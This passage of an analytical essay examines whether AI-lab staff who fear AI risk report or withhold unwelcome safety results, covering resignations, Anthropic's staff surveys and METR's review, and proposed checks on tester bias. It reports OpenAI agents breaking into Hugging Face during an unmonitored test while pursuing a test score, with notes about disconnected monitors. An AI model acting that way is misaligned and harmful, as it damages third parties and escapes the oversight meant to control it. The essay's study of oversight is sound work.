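People who speak publicly when they leave may influence those who stay, as Coxon hoped to do when he urged other researchers to call for different conditions. It is harder to predict how a colleague who is convinced of AI risk affects a testing team. She can act as an ally, like the one in the torture experiment, but others may say less because they assume she will raise every problem. The arithmetic above treats the testers as independent, so it leaves out both effects.

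### Other reasons the same people speak

If staff who worry about AI risk do report more unwelcome results, the reason might be their access rather than their beliefs, since they often work on safety and see the results first. In the fraud study, having inside information raised the chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, compared with relying on public information. Employees had an advantage because they came across evidence in their normal work. A salesperson at OpenAI who fears AI as much as any tester can't report test results she never sees.

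Many of these people were also paid to report results, including the Preparedness team member who warned OpenAI's leaders about the GPT-4o schedule and the testers who thought the 2025 update felt slightly off.

Professional standards can also be enough to make people speak up. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. Wired reported that he described, in a parting message to colleagues, a growing tension between doing rigorous research and acting as an advocate for the company. People close to the team said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about the economic harm AI might do. OpenAI defended its economists' work as rigorous.

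Cunningham objected to pressure that an economist could also face at a bank or an oil company, and his complaint did not concern catastrophic risk. Zoë Hitzig, another OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). She feared that OpenAI would eventually misuse what people had confided to the chatbot. Both had reasons to quit and speak out that did not depend on believing that AI might kill everyone.

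Comparing these cases helps to separate the explanations.

| Person | What they reported | Part of the job? | Strong belief in catastrophic risk? | Told someone who could act, before leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team member, 2024 | Too little time to test GPT-4o | Yes | Not known | Yes |
| Leike | Safety losing out to products | Partly | Yes | Yes, he argued with OpenAI's leaders |
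| Coxon | A reckless race between companies | No | Yes | Not known |
| Robinson | Too little care in launches | Yes, while at OpenAI | Apparently | Not known |
| Cunningham | Pressure on economic research | Partly | Not the reason he gave | Not known |

The only person in the table known to have raised a specific problem with testing before a launch did so as part of his job. The people with the clearest conviction about AI risk made broader complaints. The sample is small, and it is skewed because employees who resign get more attention than those who quietly stop a bad release. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests in 2026 might be a better example of conviction, but nothing is publicly known about their beliefs or jobs.

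Belief in AI risk and candor could also be correlated without either causing the other. Blunt people may be more likely both to adopt an unpopular view, such as that their own industry could end humanity, and to tell their boss that a test went badly.

A company could test this fairly easily by asking testers about their beliefs on AI risk when they join, then comparing people who have the same duties and see the same results. If those who believed in the risk reported more problems over the next two years, access and duties could not explain the difference. They might also be unusually blunt people, so the survey would have to measure that too.

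I think most ordinary reporting happens because staff have access to the results and a duty to report them. Belief in AI risk probably matters more when someone has already reported a problem, received an unsatisfactory answer and must decide whether to raise it again. By then the job no longer clearly requires her to speak, and the personal risk is growing. The three safety staff whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 say they were in roughly this position, though the company disputes why it dismissed them.

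### When conviction is a reason to keep quiet

Belief in AI risk can also push people toward silence. In any workplace, people commonly stay quiet to protect a useful relationship. A research engineer told Milliken and her coauthors that a senior partner gave him access to a lot of information. "I did not want to rock the boat and risk losing favor with him," he said. An employee worried about AI risk can reason the same way, with more at stake. She may stay quiet about a minor problem now so that executives will listen when she finds a major one.

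That is sometimes sensible, since nobody can fight over everything. But she can use the same reasoning at every later launch. It also depends on her recognizing the major problem when it arrives, and by then she may have spent years explaining smaller ones away.

The other version is more particular to AI. Anthropic calls its own work "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company argues, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave that position to others. An employee who accepts this could go on to reason as follows:

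1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI soon.
2. My company is more careful than its rivals.
3. The world is therefore safer if my company stays ahead.
4. Reporting this result would delay us or embarrass us.
5. So keeping quiet makes the world safer.

Anthropic does not endorse the last two steps. It has said it is trying to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes. But someone who sincerely holds the first three beliefs can reach the last step without being greedy or cowardly.

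This changes what the federal survey would lead us to expect. In most workplaces, loyalty to the organization conflicts with concern for the public when something goes wrong. But to an employee who believes that her company is protecting humanity from worse companies, harming the company's reputation seems to harm the public too, so the people who care most may have an extra reason not to speak.

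The argument is weak at its second step. A company is more careful than its rivals only if its staff find problems and report them. Staff who keep quiet to protect its lead make it less careful, which undermines the reason for wanting it to lead. Staff at several companies can also each believe that theirs is the responsible one, and they can't all be right. And a delay may set a company back less than the accident it prevents. OpenAI, for example, lost weeks of training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

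The reasoning also justifies public silence much better than internal silence. A news story might help a rival, but telling the head of safety that a test failed gives the company a chance to fix the problem before it does damage. Someone who believes the company must win can therefore be very candid inside it, until candor would delay a release.

Coxon says he saw this way of thinking at Anthropic. He wrote that his former colleagues understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He gave no example of anyone hiding a result for this reason, and he was describing people he had come to disagree with.

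Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon publicly and stayed at the company. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best," but said the company did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He thought the risk from present models was low.

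Hubinger's reply shows that an employee can think his company is trying hard and still say something unflattering about it under his own name. He risked less than a junior tester would by reporting an unwelcome result, because he is senior and Anthropic's leaders openly discuss extinction. Admitting that a long-term problem is unsolved also doesn't delay an upcoming launch.

Another Anthropic employee, Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, left in February 2026. He wrote in a letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He didn't say exactly why he was leaving or describe a particular decision, so the letter is evidence of pressure but not of a suppressed result.

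There is no good estimate of how often belief in AI risk leads people to stay silent, because those who keep quiet for strategic reasons have little reason to say so. Someone who stays at a company to keep her influence can at least check her own reasoning by writing down, before testing begins, which results would make her object to a release, and showing the list to a colleague. If one of those results appears and she argues that it is the wrong time to object, the colleague can ask what has changed.

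## How accurate are the warnings, and how can an outsider tell?

A tester can report her results honestly and still misinterpret them. If belief in AI risk makes people speak up more, it may also produce more false alarms, in which the danger is absent or much smaller than stated. A company that delayed a launch every time someone felt uneasy would release almost nothing.

### Noticing more, or needing less proof

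Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, separates two ways conviction could produce more warnings. A radar operator has to decide whether a faint mark on a screen is an aircraft. Operators differ in how well they can tell aircraft from noise, which is called sensitivity, and in how strong a mark has to be before they raise the alarm, which is called the criterion. Better sensitivity brings more correct alarms without more false ones, while a lower criterion brings more of both.

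Belief in AI risk could make a tester's warnings more accurate or less accurate. A tester who has spent years thinking about how a model might hide its abilities may know where to look, but she may also accept weak evidence because she thinks the harm would be terrible.

Suppose 20 out of 100 launches have a serious flaw. A convinced tester objects to 90% of the flawed launches and 30% of the sound ones. A less concerned colleague objects to 40% of the flawed launches and 5% of the sound ones.

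| Over 100 imagined launches | Convinced tester | Less concerned tester |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed launches caught, out of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Flawed launches missed | 2 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 80 sound launches | 24 | 4 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 43% | 67% |

An executive who kept a list of past warnings would trust the less concerned tester, because her objections are right two times out of three. But the list would leave out the 12 flawed launches she didn't object to.

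The theory measures sensitivity with a number called d′:

d′ = z(share of flawed launches flagged) − z(share of sound launches flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The convinced tester has a d′ of about 1.8 and her colleague about 1.4, so in this example the convinced tester notices more and also needs less evidence to raise a warning. If the convinced tester were strict enough to raise only four false alarms, she would still catch about 11 flawed launches, compared with her colleague's eight. If the colleague relaxed her standard until she caught 18, she would raise 36 or 37 false alarms, compared with the convinced tester's 24.

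If the numbers had been different, the two testers could have had the same d′. Conviction would then have made the first tester quicker to object but no better at judging. Someone who knows only that risk-concerned staff raise more warnings can't tell which situation applies.

### What a miss costs, and who pays for it

The convinced tester catches ten more flawed models than her colleague and raises 20 more false alarms. She is the better choice if letting one flawed model through does more than twice as much harm as one needless delay. But delays also cost money when the warning is right, and she causes 30 more delays in all. If all of them are counted, letting a flawed model through would have to do more than three times as much harm as a delay.

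The company and the public can prefer different testers even when they agree on the figures. If a needless delay costs $20 million, and a miss costs the company $30 million and outsiders another $500 million, the company saves money with the less concerned tester, but the company and outsiders together lose far less with the convinced one. Executives could therefore prefer the less concerned tester without misjudging any result.

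The answer also depends on how common serious flaws are. If only two launches in 100 had a serious flaw, about 6% of the convinced tester's warnings would be right, compared with about 14% of her colleague's. Choosing the convinced tester would then mean accepting around 25 extra false alarms for each additional flaw caught. Many disputes between worried staff and their managers may really be about how common serious flaws are, which neither side knows.

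False alarms can also lead managers to ignore correct warnings. If managers tire of the convinced tester and act on only half of her objections, she stops nine flawed launches, compared with eight for her colleague if managers always act on the colleague's objections.

### Experts who lean toward their own side

Forensic psychologists face a similar problem when they assess how dangerous an offender is, because either the prosecution or the defense hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie and colleagues, 2013), researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. The researchers led some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defense. All of them scored the offenders with two standard tools for estimating risk.

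The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap that large would mean the average expert on the prosecution's side rated the offender as riskier than about 80% of the experts on the other side did.

In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already agree with them. The researchers ruled this out by not letting the experts pick their side. The experts were biased even though they had been offered a two-day training workshop on the tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Daniel Murrie, the lead author, doubted that they were aware of it. "Nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" he told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*.

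An AI company's testers work for the side that wants to launch, which should push their judgments toward "safe". But a researcher whose friends and reputation are in AI safety could drift toward "unsafe". The experiment does not show how strong either pull is at an AI company, because trials are openly adversarial and a tester who owns shares and also fears catastrophe may feel both pulls at once. A company could measure the effect by giving testers the same records of a model's behavior, telling half of them that the launch team requested the review and half that a safety team did, and comparing their ratings.

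The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. That matters for AI companies because some of their most important safety judgments now depend on staff opinion.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its safety framework required extra work if the model could. The automated tests no longer helped because the model did too well on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it.

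Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the inconvenient answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card summarized the result as 0 of 16.

The company had good reason to follow up, because several of the five had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But questioning only the people who said yes could only lower the number of yes answers. If one answer in five would change after a conversation, checking only the five would leave four yes answers on average, while checking everybody would leave about six, because some of the 11 who said no would switch to yes.

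METR (2026) reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic used the same survey, and found that the total was wrong. According to METR, Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told the reviewers that the respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR thought the company should have reported one missing answer and 15 people who put the chance below 50%.

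The survey's design worried METR's reviewers more than the miscount did. Their *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at zero. The form also stated that staff's answers would help rule the stricter safeguards in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

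METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but these gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The small sample was another weakness. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed with them.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, although its published evidence didn't establish it.

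Anthropic also deserves credit for candor. Critics could attack the survey because Anthropic had described it, including the five inconvenient answers and the follow-up. Anthropic also called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared an extra report on the risk of sabotage.

The next survey, of 18 people, covered Claude Mythos Preview. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic wrote that it suspected "those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", but it published the original answers without holding one. That was fairer than questioning only the people who had said yes, though Anthropic was still guessing that any corrections would be in its favor. The share of worrying answers was about the same as in February, although the new model was considerably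 more capable, so a survey this small and coarse may not detect even a large change.

Anthropic's system cards from June and July 2026 don't report a staff survey in their sections on AI research. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relied most on its experience using the model every day. It also cited mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses and internal measures of research speed that it mostly keeps private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes much the same case. The dropped survey was weak evidence, but it gave the only published count of how many staff disagreed.

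### "Rogue" agents or careless engineering?

Some critics think people who worry about AI risk misdescribe incidents even when they have the facts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made this argument about the attack on Hugging Face. She said on X that calling the models "rogue" led to "groupthink", according to Common Dreams.

Khlaaf explained her objection in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said OpenAI had trained its agents to hack and to work together, then given them an impossible task in an insecure environment without monitoring. In her view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and words such as "scheming" make the product look powerful and the company look less responsible for what happened. She said that a nuclear plant can also run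 out of control, and that nobody concludes from Chernobyl that the reactor was intelligent.

She also said the outside investigators should have admitted that they couldn't reach a clear conclusion, because they had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. The agents' talk of sacrifice for the group might imitate old hacker message boards in their training data. To judge intent, an investigator would need to know what data OpenAI had used and which behavior it had rewarded.

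Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity academic, shared part of her view. Asked whether the agent had run amok, he told Scientific American that it had not.

In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepted that the models had kept the goal OpenAI gave them, which was to score well on the test. He still found it "deeply misleading" to say that they hadn't gone rogue, because the classic worry about AI is that a system will pursue its assigned goal by means nobody wanted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute made a point similar to the one Khlaaf disputed, writing that no person had misused the AI to do harm and that "the AI itself was the attacker".

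Much of this argument is about words, since both sides accept that OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to do well on a test. OpenAI has admitted that its training sometimes rewarded getting around obstacles. This supports Khlaaf's explanation of where the behavior came from, but it also supports Haggstrom, who worries about models learning such behavior by accident.

Khlaaf's objection to predictions is stronger. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, so nobody can show that Cotra was wrong. But the OpenAI employees who had emailed executives about monitoring made a claim that anyone with access could check, and it was true whether or not the agents had intentions. Khlaaf's account supports them, since it emphasizes the missing monitoring.

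A person who holds an exaggerated view of AI may still be right that the monitoring was off, so an outsider can set aside the larger theory behind a warning and look for the part that somebody could test.

### How good is the public evidence?

The known cases vary a lot in how much an outsider can verify.

| Episode | Who said it | Documents seen by reporters | Company's response | Independent check |
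|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week to test GPT-4o, 2024 | Three anonymous insiders | None known | Confirmed the week, denied cutting corners | None |
| Days to test o3, 2025 | Eight anonymous people | None known | Said testing had become more efficient | Partial: METR called its own time short |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Daniel Kokotajlo, by name | None known | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it | None beyond Microsoft's admission |
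| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | OpenAI, about unnamed testers | OpenAI's published account | Admitted the mistake | Users saw the behavior |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, 2026 | The Midas Project | OpenAI's framework and system card | Disputed the critics' reading | No court ruling |
| Unmonitored tests, 2026 | Two anonymous employees | Emails from before the attack | Said it took concerns seriously | None of the emails; OpenAI admitted the gap |
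| Agents' notes and disconnected monitors, 2026 | Anonymous sources | None known | Alleged "several inaccuracies" | None; OpenAI later confirmed the notes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 2026 | Saachi Jain, by name | None known; scores unpublished | The company made the claim itself | None |
| Three staff fired, 2026 | All three, by name | None that settles the dispute | Said they had mishandled information | None |
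| Unreleased models, 2026 | More than two dozen anonymous sources | None cited | Both companies described their precautions | None |

Anonymous sources have been more accurate in these cases than one might expect. When they described past events, the companies often ended up agreeing with them. OpenAI, for example, confirmed the week of testing, the lack of monitoring and the agents' notes, at least in outline.

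The sources' judgments are much harder to confirm. Nobody has shown that a week of testing was too short for GPT-4o, or that the unreleased models are too dangerous to sell. With more sources, Mills could have shown that many employees believe the models are too dangerous, but not that those employees are right.

The number of sources can also mislead when a story contains several claims, because readers may apply that number to all of them. Three people told Reuters about the notes, but only one said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish that either the notes or the disconnections had anything to do with the attack on Hugging Face, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

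The last column is nearly empty, so an outsider often depends on what a company chooses to confirm.

### The missing denominator

The table of episodes can't be used to calculate how often warnings are right, because that requires a count of all warnings. The table includes only cases that became public, and whether a case becomes public depends partly on how it turned out.

In the earlier example, the convinced tester raised 42 warnings, of which 18 were right. If half of the correct warnings eventually reach a newspaper, perhaps because something goes wrong, but only one in 12 of the false alarms does, the public will hear of nine correct warnings and two mistaken ones. She will seem to be right 82% of the time, when her real figure is 43%. This could happen even if journalists did nothing wrong, because they look for claims they can confirm and few people want to read about false alarms.

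Other gaps in the record make staff who worry about AI risk look less useful than they are. As with the corporate frauds, it omits problems that managers quietly fix. If a company heeds a warning and cancels a release, the harm doesn't happen, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's customers will never find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have helped or harmed them.

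Staff who stay silent are even harder to count. The less concerned tester in the example left no evidence of having missed 12 flawed launches, and a colleague who saw the flaw and kept quiet would leave none either.

Even with complete records, it would take a long time to tell whose warnings are more accurate. After 100 launches, the convinced tester's 18 correct warnings out of 42 would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 29% to 58%, and her colleague's eight out of 12 with 39% to 86%. These ranges overlap, and few people will see that many launches, since even David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for only 12.

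### What a survey could add

Surveys of staff could fill part of this gap, but Anthropic used its surveys to ask what a model could do, not whether anyone had kept quiet about a problem. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 by March 2027.

METR's own employees reported the smallest change of any group the survey examined. METR thinks they may have remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. This is some evidence against the idea that people who work on AI risk will always overrate what the models can do. But it comes from one group's answers to one question, and people can fear AI while thinking it adds little to their own work.

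A more useful survey would ask every tester how many inconvenient results she had seen in the past year, how many she had reported, to whom, and what happened. People may not answer honestly if they think their employer could identify them. One established remedy is to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether they have ever kept such a result to themselves, and have each person toss a coin in private before answering. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and the rest answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the total can still be used to estimate how many people have done it. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of staff have kept a result to themselves.

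The method needs a few hundred participants for a reasonably precise answer, and more than one company may have to take part. An outside body would have to run it, because staff who suspect their employer of punishing critics are unlikely to trust a form that the employer wrote.

### Checks that limit bias without discouraging reports

The simplest protection is to decide before testing what result would matter. Anthropic wrote that it set no threshold in advance for its survey about Opus 4.6, although it would have expected many yes answers if the model had reached the level in question. If it had promised to apply the extra safeguards after, say, three yes answers, it would have had to explain why five were not enough. Such a rule also stops a worried tester from lowering the bar after seeing a result she dislikes. The forensic experiment suggests that the rule would help, since the experts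 showed less bias with the tool that left less to their judgment.

Thresholds don't cover dangers that nobody thought of, such as the flattery in the 2025 update to GPT-4o. So testers should be able to object on other grounds, as long as they say they are doing so and explain what evidence would change their minds.

Companies can borrow another precaution from experimental science and not tell graders which model's behavior they are grading. A grader who doesn't know whether a transcript comes from the launch candidate or its predecessor can't favor either. This works less well for a model with a recognizable style.

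Replication can filter out many of the false alarms. Suppose an outside evaluator repeats the test behind each of the convinced tester's 42 warnings, confirming 90% of the real flaws and mistakenly confirming 20% of the false alarms. That leaves about 16 real flaws and five false alarms, so 77% of the confirmed warnings are right. The company would catch twice as many flaws as the less concerned tester does, with about the same number of needless delays. The convinced tester would not have to be more cautious, as long as her warnings were treated as reasons to investigate rather than as final findings.

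A second test will repeat the errors of the first if the evaluator and the original tester use the same flawed method or share the same assumptions. Khlaaf wants auditing to be compulsory. The company would not choose its auditor, and the two would not have similar funding structures or a friendly relationship. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report fell short of that standard because Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR says it wants companies in future reviews to have control only over redactions.

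Outside evaluators also need enough time, because a rushed replication can miss a real flaw just as a rushed first test can. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In a passage that Anthropic printed in the system card, METR said that a more confident answer would require more time, tests and information.

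Recorded dissent would supply some of the missing denominator. Before the launch meeting, each tester could privately write down the probability that the model has a serious flaw, and what would count as such a flaw over the next six months. This would protect the forecast from pressure in the meeting. The company can later score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a flaw and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. If a flaw appears, a tester who gave it 30% scores 0.49 and one who gave it 5% scores 0.90. If no flaw appears, they score 0.09 and almost zero. Over many launches, testers who always predict disaster and testers who never do will both score badly.

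The company could publish how many testers objected to each release without naming them, as Anthropic in effect did when it disclosed its five inconvenient answers. With a team of three, even the number might reveal who objected, so a small team would have to combine the counts from several launches. When a warning stops a release, the company should keep testing the shelved model, because otherwise it will never learn whether the person who objected was right.
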